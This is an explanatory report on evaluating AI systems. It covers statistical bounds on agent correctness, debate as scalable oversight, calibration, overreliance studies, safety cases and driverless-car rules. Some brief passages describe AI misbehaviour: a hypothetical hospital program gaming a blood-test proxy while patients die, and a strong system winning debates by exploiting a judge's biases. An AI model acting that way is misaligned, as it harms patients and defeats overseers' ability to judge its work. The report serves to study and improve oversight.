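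Their method uses e-values, which are nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the amount a $1 stake becomes when someone bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. Suppose the hypothesis is that an edit made the program faster. If it did, betting against the hypothesis makes no money on average, so a stake that grows to $20 is strong evidence that it didn't.

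Suppose an agent makes M decisions, and eᵢ is the e-value against the hypothesis that decision i was correct. A simple version of the estimate is

upper bound on share correct = Σᵢ max( 1/M − w(eᵢ − 1), 0 )

where w is a weight that the evaluator sets in advance. If a decision was correct, eᵢ averages at most 1, so its term averages at least 1/M. If the decision was wrong, its term can't be below zero. On average, the sum is therefore at least as large as the true share of correct decisions.

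Take 10 decisions, each with w = 0.1. Four have an e-value of 2 or more and contribute nothing. Another four have an e-value of 1, which is no evidence either way, and contribute 0.1 each. The last two have an e-value of 0.5 and contribute 0.15 each. The upper bound on the share correct is 0.4 + 0.3, or 70%. Doing the same with e-values against the hypothesis that each decision was wrong gives an upper bound on the share of mistakes. Subtracting that from 100% gives a lower bound on the share correct.

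The decisions don't have to be independent, and the evaluator can stop early if the agent starts doing harm. Both features suit agents, since each edit changes the program that the next one starts from. But every decision needs real measurements that reflect how people will use the result, and a valid way to turn those measurements into e-values. With little evidence, the bounds may be too far apart to be useful. The bounds also hold only on average, so Cho and colleagues provide separate confidence intervals for a single run.

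The researchers tested the method on Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, asking each for up to 50 edits to speed up NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. They timed each edit against the previous version on 10 to 150 randomly generated networks, stopping early if the evidence became strong. If an edit counted as correct only when it cut the running time by at least 5%, the estimated lower bound on the share of correct edits was about 15% for Opus, and the estimated upper bound for Haiku was 11%. This suggests that Opus made useful edits more often, but each model was run only once, on one library, and the researchers present the test as a case study.

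In this study, "correct" meant only that the program ran faster. In another of the paper's examples, a change must improve its target without causing more crashes, which is closer to what most users want.

### Help for a weaker judge

Leela's rook move was hard to judge, but a beginner could verify its flaw. Finding White's route to checkmate may take a strong player, but anyone who knows the rules can follow it once somebody points it out. Many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 can take two dozen divisions, while checking that 89 × 97 works takes one multiplication. No such quick check could show that AlphaGo's 37th move was good, because its benefits depended on how the rest of the game might go.

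Checking can also go wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person as the checker and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these rates are 20% and 5%. A false claim then gets through one check at most 25% of the time, and through five independent checks at most 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. But if the person misreads the same chart each time, the extra checks add almost nothing. Evaluators also have to measure both rates, using claims they already know to be true or false.

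When nobody can check a whole decision, it may help to split it up. Suppose a program recommends an unusual cancer drug. A doctor who would never have thought of the drug can still check whether the patient's tumour has the relevant mutation and whether the trial the program cites found a benefit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies this idea to disagreements by reducing them to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

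Splitting a decision into parts helps only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. If a decision has ten parts and the doctor judges each one correctly 95% of the time, the chance of judging all ten correctly is about 60%, assuming the errors are independent. At 99% each, it rises to about 90%. The doctor also has to notice anything missing from the list, such as a dangerous interaction with another medicine.

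In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested this with people doing the arguing. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the mistakes with a single adviser occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point that evidence out.

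A newer experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), is less encouraging. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028), a useful gain, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that result has a p-value of 1.0 and provides no real support for the claim. As the title indicates, weaker AI models didn't benefit from debate as the human judges did.

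Debate may also become less reliable as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight, each set up as a game. For a given gap in skill between the judge and the system, debate worked best, but the success rate of all four fell as the system grew stronger. A strong system may learn to win by appealing to the judge's biases. If both debating systems make the same error, the debate may not expose it.

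### Consistent and wrong

Shared mistakes are common enough to matter. In October 2026, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They changed the questions in up to ten ways, such as rewording them, translating them or reordering the options, and made three versions of each change.

Consistency was still informative. Models were wrong about 6% of the time when their answers were highly consistent, compared with 34% when they weren't. But the models were so often consistent that the highly consistent answers included 60% of all errors (1,213 of 2,014). In 77.7% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. An evaluator who accepted only consistent answers would have reduced the error rate by about a third.

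A second model didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that both models were consistently wrong in 159 of the cases they had in common, about 3.5 times as many as expected if the models' errors were independent. The study covers only finance, so the figures may differ in other fields. Evaluators in another field can estimate their own by applying their consistency check to a small set of questions with known answers and counting the errors it misses.

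A system can also be consistent in pursuing the wrong aim. Suppose a hospital program chooses treatments that make patients' blood tests look good on the day they go home. It could treat identical patients identically, make blood-test forecasts that add up perfectly, and have a high α, even if more of its patients died within a year than under ordinary care. Helping the judge check the program's claims about blood tests wouldn't reveal the extra deaths.

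An evaluator could judge a medical program's decisions by comparing deaths among its patients over the following year with deaths among similar patients under ordinary care. The evaluator should choose an outcome that people ultimately care about, and preferably one that the developers didn't use to train or score the program. The program could harm patients during that year, so a hospital should start with few patients and look for earlier warning signs, such as readmissions.

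Forecasts can take even longer to check. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions about events up to 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Once the answers are known, researchers can check whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate over several years. The correlations found so far come from questions that resolved within a few months. Fluri and colleagues also point out that a prediction can change what happens. If a program predicts that a bridge will collapse and engineers reinforce it, the bridge will stand and the forecast will look wrong.

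Go players can test a surprising move by having strong programs play thousands of games from the same position, with and without the move. But a hospital can't replay a patient's treatment the same way, and its doctors are likely to overrule the recommendations that surprise them most. If they reject every surprising recommendation, the hospital will never learn which ones were right. As with the blood-sample routes, making some low-stakes choices at random could provide the missing evidence.

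## Matching people's trust to the system's reliability

A doctor loses the benefit of a program's good recommendations by rejecting every one that is surprising, but will carry out bad ones by accepting them all. Patients' outcomes therefore depend on when the doctor follows the program as well as how often the program is right, so an evaluator has to measure both.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

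*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where they could lose something. Reliance is a behavior, such as following the system's advice or leaving it to act alone. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it does the job.

People's trust in a system often doesn't match their use of it. A nurse may trust the hospital robot and still carry a blood sample herself because loading the robot takes too long. Another nurse may distrust the robot and use it anyway because nobody else is free. Predictions based on a questionnaire about trust would be wrong for both nurses, so evaluators who want to know whether people will use a system should observe their behavior.

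In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two ways of using automation badly, misuse and disuse, which most researchers now call overreliance and underreliance. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

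Overreliance means following a system when the available information favours doing something else, and underreliance means rejecting it when the information favours following it. Following advice that turns out to be wrong therefore isn't always overreliance. If a program is right 90% of the time and a doctor has no reason to doubt it in a particular case, following it is a good decision even when it is wrong. Researchers can rarely see all the information people have, so they usually count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice over many cases.

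Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which designers often cause by forgetting how rare the problem they want to detect is. Suppose an alarm detects 95% of damaged blood samples and also goes off for 5% of intact ones. If one sample in 200 is damaged, then 10,000 samples will produce about 48 real alarms and 498 false ones. Only about one alarm in 11 is real, so nurses will probably start to ignore them all.

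Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust also needs resolution, meaning it rises and falls noticeably as the system's ability changes, and specificity, meaning it attaches to particular functions. A nurse with specific trust might rely on the robot to find the laboratory but not to notice a leaking tube.

### When 80% confidence is accurate and useless

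A system can help people decide when to rely on it by reporting how confident it is. Its confidence is calibrated if it is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80%, in about 95% of the cases where it reports 95%, and so on.

Suppose three programs each judge 100 medical images, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard. All three programs get 48 of the easy images and 32 of the hard ones right, for a total of 80. They differ only in the confidence they report. The Brier score works here as it did for forecasts, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Program A reports 80% every time, so its score is

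(80 × (0.8 − 1)² + 20 × (0.8 − 0)²) / 100 = (3.2 + 12.8) / 100 = 0.160

Now suppose the hospital has time for a doctor to check 50 of the images, and chooses those with the lowest confidence:

| Program | Confidence on easy images | Confidence on hard images | Brier score | Mistakes among the 50 checked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.160 | About 10 of 20 |
| B | 96% | 64% | 0.134 | 18 of 20 |
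| C | 99% | 90% | 0.169 | 18 of 20 |

Program A is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor can't use its confidence to decide which images to check, so the hospital might as well choose them at random. Program C is overconfident and has the worst Brier score of the three, yet the doctor can use its confidence to find nearly all the mistakes.

The Brier score combines these two qualities, and a standard formula separates them:

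Brier score = calibration error − resolution + p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that are right. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the real success rate at that confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between those success rates and p. For Program C, the calibration error is 0.034, the resolution is 0.026 and p(1 − p) is 0.160, which gives 0.169 after rounding. Program A has zero calibration error but also zero resolution.

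Evaluators should report the parts separately, because calibration is much easier to repair. The hospital could relabel Program C's "99%" as 96% and its "90%" as 64%, which would turn it into Program B. Relabelling can't help Program A, because it gives every image the same number.

Program A's calibration also depends on the mix of easy and hard images. If the share of hard images at the hospital rises to 80%, Program A will be right only about 70% of the time while still reporting 80% confidence. Program B will stay calibrated as long as its success rates on easy and hard images don't change.

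Checking calibration takes more cases than people might expect. If a program is right on 48 of 50 images, its real success rate could be from about 86% to over 99%. An evaluator with only those 50 images couldn't tell whether a figure of 96% was accurate or too high.

### Robots that report their limits

A robot's task usually involves many decisions in a row, so the robot needs a measure of confidence that covers the whole task. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a robot assess its own ability to complete a task and report this to the user, which the paper calls machine self-confidence. It points out that methods for explaining a robot's decisions usually assume that the robot can do the task. A user may first need to know whether to give it the task.

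Their framework divides self-confidence into five factors. For the hospital robot, these might work as follows:

| Factor | Question about a delivery |
|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How likely is the planned route to get the sample there on time? |
| Solver quality | Did the robot have enough computing time to find a good route? |
| Model quality | Does its model of the building match the real one? |
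| Alignment quality | Does its goal match what the nurse wants? |
| Past experience | How did it do on similar deliveries? |

A person sets the standard for each factor. To assess the outcome, the robot could simulate 1,000 deliveries along its planned route. If 930 arrive within the 15 minutes that a nurse allows, it might report high confidence. If the nurse instead needs the sample within ten minutes and only 600 arrive by then, the robot should report much lower confidence in the same plan.

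But the robot runs these simulations on its own model of the building. If its map wrongly lists a jammed door as repaired, nearly all the simulated deliveries will arrive on time and the robot will be too confident. The model-quality factor should catch this, but Israelsen and colleagues show how to compute only outcome assessment and solver quality, and leave the other three factors, including model quality, as open problems. A hospital should therefore check the robot's reports against its real deliveries, as it would check any other forecast.

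### What 100 decisions can reveal

Even perfectly calibrated confidence only helps if people use it well. Suppose a doctor and a program each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The program is right on 90 and the doctor, working alone, on 80. If their errors are independent, we would expect:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 72 | 18 |
| Program wrong | 8 | 2 |

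The doctor now sees the program's answers and makes the final decisions. The two agree on 74 questions, 72 of them correctly, so the doctor's choice matters only in the other 26. The program's answer is a useful correction in 18 of these and a harmful one in 8. A doctor who accepted every useful correction and resisted every harmful one would get 72 + 18 + 8 = 98 right, more than either could alone.

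A more realistic doctor might accept 12 of the 18 useful corrections and resist 4 of the 8 harmful ones, getting 72 + 12 + 4 = 88 cases right. That is better than the 80 the doctor would get right alone, but worse than the 90 the program would get right if it decided every case. To beat the program, the number of useful corrections the doctor accepts plus the number of harmful ones the doctor resists must be more than 18.

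Counting how often the doctor follows the program won't show this. The doctor in this example followed it in 16 of the 26 disagreements. Another doctor who also followed it 16 times could have got from 80 to 96 answers right, depending on which 16 cases those were. An evaluator therefore needs to know the doctor's own answer, the program's answer, the final decision and the right answer for every case.

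The possible benefit also depends on whether the doctor and the program make the same errors. If the doctor would also have missed all ten questions that the program gets wrong, following the program never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and even perfect judgment about when to follow it can't raise the total above 90.

### Following a robot into the smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on overreliance. A robot guided each of 26 people to a room, and half of them saw it do this badly. Minutes later, the researchers staged a fire, with smoke in the hallway and an alarm, and all 26 people followed the robot's directions to an exit.

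Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. When it performed badly, it might go to the wrong room first and circle there twice. During the alarm, it pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door people had entered through. The researchers had expected people to ignore the robot if they had seen it make mistakes.

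The researchers recruited 42 volunteers in all, mostly students. Those who weren't in the main experiment presumably took part in smaller follow-up studies. In some of these, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

The main result is striking, but the sample is small. Only about 13 people saw the robot fail beforehand, and although all of them still followed it, we can be 95% confident only that at least 79% of similar people would do so. It is also hard to say why they followed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers considered whether the participants had realised that they weren't in danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that they had to follow the robot to finish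 the experiment. Someone who follows a robot out of politeness relies on it without trusting it, so the study is better evidence of overreliance than of overtrust.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

People can also give up on a good system too quickly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 people read the applications of former business students and predicted how well each had done. A statistical model also predicted each student's performance. Before the paid round, participants saw 15 practice results for the model, themselves, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay for the next ten students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

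In the paid round, the model's forecasts were wrong by 22 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants', and would have earned $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model's results were significantly less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The same thing happened when 1,036 people online predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, although the model's error was only about half theirs. It also happened when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's.

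Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of practice results, and for 83% of them the model had done better. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the comparison with only these people in the four experiments that allowed it, and the effect was still significant in three.

Losing some confidence in the model may have been reasonable, since an average error of more than 20 points is probably worse than most people expected. The participants' mistake was failing to apply the same standard to themselves. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among people who had seen the model's results. People's confidence in their own forecasts barely changed after they saw their own errors, which were larger than the model's. Seeing the model's results may have made people's trust in it more accurate, even though it made their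 decisions about whether to rely on it worse.

The evidence does not show that people generally dislike algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. They also review earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes, and avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

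That last finding seems to conflict with the fake fire, where people followed the robot even though they had seen it fail. The results may differ because the forecasters saw the model make errors at the task they were about to give it, whereas the robot made its early errors while leading people to a meeting room. The Christian Science Monitor reports that people decided not to follow the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself. They may treat guiding visitors and guiding an evacuation as separate abilities, even though the robot needs to find its way in both. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, the researchers suggested another reason, which is that people may have seen the robot as an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency.

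### Do people and AI do better together?

Each of these experiments tests one situation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different kinds of score, it uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

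People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 means that the average combination would score at the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores. In the example above, the 88 likewise beats the doctor's 80 but not the program's 90.

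The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When the AI was better alone, adding a person made things worse (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). One study of image and text judgments illustrates this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

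Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That would explain why adding people improved results on the bird task but worsened them on the review task. This pattern is worrying for evaluators because people may be least able to correct the systems that outperform them.

A much larger update in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) had similar results. It covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included AI working alone, so there is much less evidence for the second figure.

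AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the update. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual numbers are likely to be wrong. These errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to create the overall pattern, which also appeared in the earlier analysis. Choosing whichever of the two did better in each experiment also sets the standard slightly too high, because the winner may have been lucky, and this could account for some of the shortfall.

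Neither analysis shows that people should stop supervising AI. Most of the experiments measured accuracy, speed or quality, and a hospital may also want a doctor there to take responsibility, talk to the patient and notice anything unusual. But an organisation that adds a person only to make decisions more accurate should test whether doing so improves accuracy, as the trials of breast screening and bail advice did.

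### Comparing the remedies

A remedy can change how often people follow a system without making their decisions any better. Here are some invented results for the doctor in the 100-question example:

| | Useful corrections accepted (of 18) | Harmful corrections resisted (of 8) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 12 | 4 | 88 |
| A remedy that makes the doctor more trusting | 15 | 1 | 88 |
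| A remedy that makes the doctor more sceptical | 10 | 6 | 88 |
| A remedy that helps the doctor tell the cases apart | 15 | 6 | 93 |

Only the last remedy is worthwhile, but either of the other two might appear to work in a study that measured just trust or acceptance.

**Showing the system's confidence**, which could help people tell the cases apart, made no significant difference on average in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. One possible reason is that many systems' confidence has poor resolution, like Program A's. Another is that people also need to know how likely they are to be right themselves. If a program is 70% confident, a doctor who is right 60% of the time on such cases should usually accept its answer, but one who is right 90% of the time usually should not.

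**Disclosing the system's limits** has some support from a recent experiment. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to rate an AI program's judgments of 15 skin marks. Some people first learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the program's answer a great deal. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the program's performance. Compared with giving people little information, disclosing the limits made a significant difference to how closely their trust matched performance on three measures, and to how closely their estimates of the program's accuracy matched performance on four.

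The information people received had a small effect. It explained about 3% of the variation in how well their ratings matched the program's performance, while the particular 15 cases they saw explained about 30%. Participants only rated the program and never had to act on its advice, so the study measured trust, not reliance. Disclosure takes little effort and users have a right to know about serious limits, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a warning has matched users' trust to the system's reliability.

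**Explanations** have mixed results. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 update, studies with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those studies may have differed in other ways. People can also improve on their own scores by accepting more answers from a system that performs better than they do. In a simulated evacuation in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), explanations made people more likely to follow a robot when the crowd was going another way. Whether that is useful or dangerous depends on whether the robot is right, and its stated reasons may not be the real ones.

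**Practice with feedback** should help, because people can compare both the system's answers and their own with the correct ones. But Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants almost exactly this kind of practice, and the participants became less willing to use the better forecaster. Fifteen practice cases may also be too few. If the doctor and the program from the 100-question example each answered 15 questions, the doctor would do at least as well as the program about 30% of the time. Ventura and colleagues found no improvement over 15 cases either, but they never showed participants the right answers, so their study provides little evidence about feedback. A fairer test would use many more cases and show people running totals of their own errors and the system's.

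**Forcing a first judgment** means making people commit to their own answer before they see the system's. In their review of earlier research, Ventura and colleagues report that this reduces overreliance and can improve the final decisions. It takes extra time, and it might make people too attached to their first answer, like the more sceptical doctor in the table. But it is the only one of these remedies that gives evaluators a record of what the person would have decided alone, which they need to count the useful and harmful corrections. For that reason, it seems the best remedy to try first where there is time.

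Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting users make such changes may be a good way to reduce underreliance on a system that performs better than they do, provided the changes are too small to do much damage.

An organisation can also divide the work between the system and the person according to what each does best. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that did this, too few to show a benefit. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results compared with both people alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the person or the system alone (p = 0.031). This doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement, but the approach makes sense when the system's confidence has good resolution. A hospital with Program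 B could let it decide the easy images and give the hard ones to doctors, if the doctors are right on more than 64% of the hard ones.

Systems that ask people for help can also rely on them too much, as the Waymo car did when it passed a school bus after a remote worker's wrong answer. The car's designers need to know how often remote workers answer correctly.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

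Some researchers think the field pays too much attention to calibrating trust. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI program recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker had good reason to trust the program's answer, but knowing that does little to help us judge whether the hiker made a good decision.

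Benk and Sokol accept that calibrating trust is useful when people know the possible actions, the possible results and what counts as a right answer, but they argue that many important decisions don't meet these conditions. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or called someone more experienced, and might care more about staying dry than about arriving early. Asking only whether to trust the recommendation leaves out these options and priorities. An AI system may also change what its users want, which leaves evaluators without a fixed standard for judging its advice.

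A questionnaire score can't show whether people's trust matches a system's reliability unless someone also measures the system. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) argues that moderate to high trust is healthier than the highest possible trust, and offers cut-off scores for a trust questionnaire. These are based on surveys of 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 people about paying by face, who had watched a short video about the technology. The cut-offs don't depend on how well any system works, yet complete trust might be a mistake with one system and nearly right with another.

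Lee and See's account of trust already covers part of the hiker's problem, though. The program was reliable about distance, and the hiker treated this as a reason to trust it about which path to take in a storm. With better specificity, the hiker would have trusted it only about distance. Despite the general complaint, calibration is also still as useful for the parts of a decision that have right answers. Before choosing a path, the hiker would still want to know whether it rains eight times out of ten when the program gives an "80% chance of rain."

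Benk and Sokol discuss a different reply, from Guo and colleagues, who in 2024 used statistical decision theory to define how well a rational person could do with the AI's advice. This gives evaluators an exact standard for reliance, like the 98 in the 100-question example. Benk and Sokol object that this standard works only after someone has settled the options and the values, which is often the hardest part. That is true, and it is a reason to evaluate that part too while still measuring reliance.

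Suppose a program advises a patient with advanced cancer who is choosing between a harsh treatment and a few comfortable months at home. Evaluators can check whether its survival forecasts are calibrated and whether patients give them the right weight. They should also check whether the program mentions staying at home and whether it asks what the patient wants before recommending anything.

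## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to let the system act

By this stage an evaluator may have simulator results, error rates, a diagnosis of past failures and a record of how people use the system. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence is enough to let the system act, and where. No single result is enough to decide this, because each covers only part of the system's work. Engineers in dangerous industries therefore combine their evidence in a safety case.

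### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be false. "The robot is safe" is too vague because it doesn't specify which robot, where it will operate, or what it will do.

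The evidence consists of test results, records and proofs, and the argument is the explanation of why they support the claim. People often leave the argument out. A robot's record of 300 deliveries without losing a sample is evidence, but someone still has to explain why the next 300 will be similar.

A good safety case also lists the doubts that could defeat it. A patient may report that the robot bumped her, which contradicts the claim. Or an engineer may notice that the trial took place in August, when the corridors were half empty, which doesn't change the evidence but weakens the argument based on it. The developer can respond to a doubt with more evidence or a narrower claim. If neither is possible, the doubt should stay in the document so the decision-maker can see it.

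### A short case for the hospital robot

Suppose a hospital wants to approve this claim: "With its current software, the robot can safely carry routine blood samples from the third-floor ward to the laboratory between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., without a person approving each trip." The claim depends on several smaller ones:

| Claim | Main evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot won't hit anyone hard enough to injure them | Crash tests with dummies, and a speed limiter that works separately from the planning software | The dummies may not represent a frail patient who falls easily |
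| At least 95% of samples arrive in usable condition | 1,000 supervised deliveries, of which 970 succeeded | The trial may have missed the busiest hours |
| The robot never enters the corridor when it believes the door is jammed | A formal proof about the program that picks the route | The robot's belief may be false |
| The robot stops and calls for help when it can't continue safely | Tests in which engineers cover its sensors and cut its wireless connection | A different fault may occur |
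| A nurse responds within five minutes | Unannounced drills on every shift | Nurses may respond more slowly after many false alarms |

The 970 successes give a 95% interval of about 95.7% to 98.0%, so they support the second claim, but they are poor evidence for the first. Even if nobody was hurt in those 1,000 trips, by the rule of three the true injury rate could be as high as three per 1,000. At 40 trips a day, that would be an injury about every eight days. Crash tests are much more informative about injuries because engineers can make the robot hit a dummy as often as they like, but these tests don't measure whether samples arrive.

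The proof can't replace either kind of evidence, since a robot that wrongly believes the door works can still get stuck behind it. Testing the robot also can't show how quickly a nurse will respond.

The overall claim is also less certain than its parts. If the evaluator is 95% confident in each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. The next test should address the weakest claim. If that claim is about the nurses' response, more deliveries would do little to reduce that risk.

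### Standards for driverless cars

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, applies this approach to autonomous products, including driverless cars. It sets out what a safety case has to cover, such as sensor faults, other road users, maintenance and software updates. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements to show whether the case still holds once the product is in use. But it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles, so a company that follows it still has to decide how safe the product must be and defend that decision.

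Waymo published its approach to safety cases in 2023. The main claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, which Waymo supports with evidence about the cars' hardware and software, their driving behaviour, and the company's operations. Operations matter because a car that drives well may still depend on a remote worker who gives it a wrong answer. Waymo has also published much of its crash data but not the complete safety case, so outsiders can't check how it resolved every doubt.

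New United Nations rules for driverless vehicles also rely on safety cases. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the rules in June 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, record safety data and monitor the cars after release. According to a session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, the rules depend more on these duties and the safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests. That makes sense for a system that faces too many situations to test, but it gives the people who judge the safety case wide discretion.

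The rules come in two versions, under two treaties. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) shows that one version, Regulation 185, was still a draft in July, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Regulation 185 becomes binding on the countries that accept it unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of 30 July 2026, a period that was still running in November 2026. The other version is a global technical regulation, which countries may write into their own law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains.

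The United States has no federal approval process for driverless cars like the one Britain is building. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states decide who may operate them without a driver. NHTSA plans to update its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The agency is taking comments until July 2027.

### Britain in late 2026

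Britain will require a driverless car to pass two checks. The first, type approval, covers technical standards. In the second, authorisation, the government decides whether the car can drive itself safely and legally. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes the safety principles for authorisation, using the "careful and competent" standard. The details of the process will need a further consultation. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the full system in the second half of 2027.

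Companies can already apply for permits to carry passengers without a driver. The rules for these permits took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) considers criteria for this consent well beyond crashes, including congestion, accessibility, passengers' safety and how the cars deal with emergency services.

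*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that nobody had used the new permits by early September. Uber and the British company Wayve launched a service in London that month under ordinary private-hire rules, which require a human driver. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that they had safety authorisation for 15 supervised vehicles, and Transport for London said that no operator had begun the approval process for driverless ones. No regulator had therefore yet accepted the evidence for removing the driver from what the companies called a robotaxi.

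### Qualifying an AI agent for one kind of work

A company can give an AI agent a much narrower permission than a car, by letting it finish some cases alone and sending the rest to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, published a method in September 2026 for deciding how many cases a person needs to review. They tried it on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each question, the agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The method has four steps:

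1. The company defines a correct result and sets a target for the agent and its reviewers together. The main target here was 76% correct.
2. The agent does half of the cases. The researchers look for the confidence level above which they can accept its verdicts without review, choosing the one that needs the least review while beating the target by five percentage points.
3. They fix this rule so that nobody can adjust it later.
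4. They apply the rule to the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound reaches the target.

The combined reliability is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 70.4% of the second half of the cases alone and got about 83.7% of those right. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the others right, so

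R = 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9 ≈ 0.856

The lower bound was 82.6%, so Claude Sonnet 5 qualified with people reviewing 29.6% of its cases. GPT-5.4 was almost equally accurate on its own (72.8% on the first half, compared with 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 5), but people had to review 39.2% of its cases. Its confidence was a less reliable guide to which of its answers were right.

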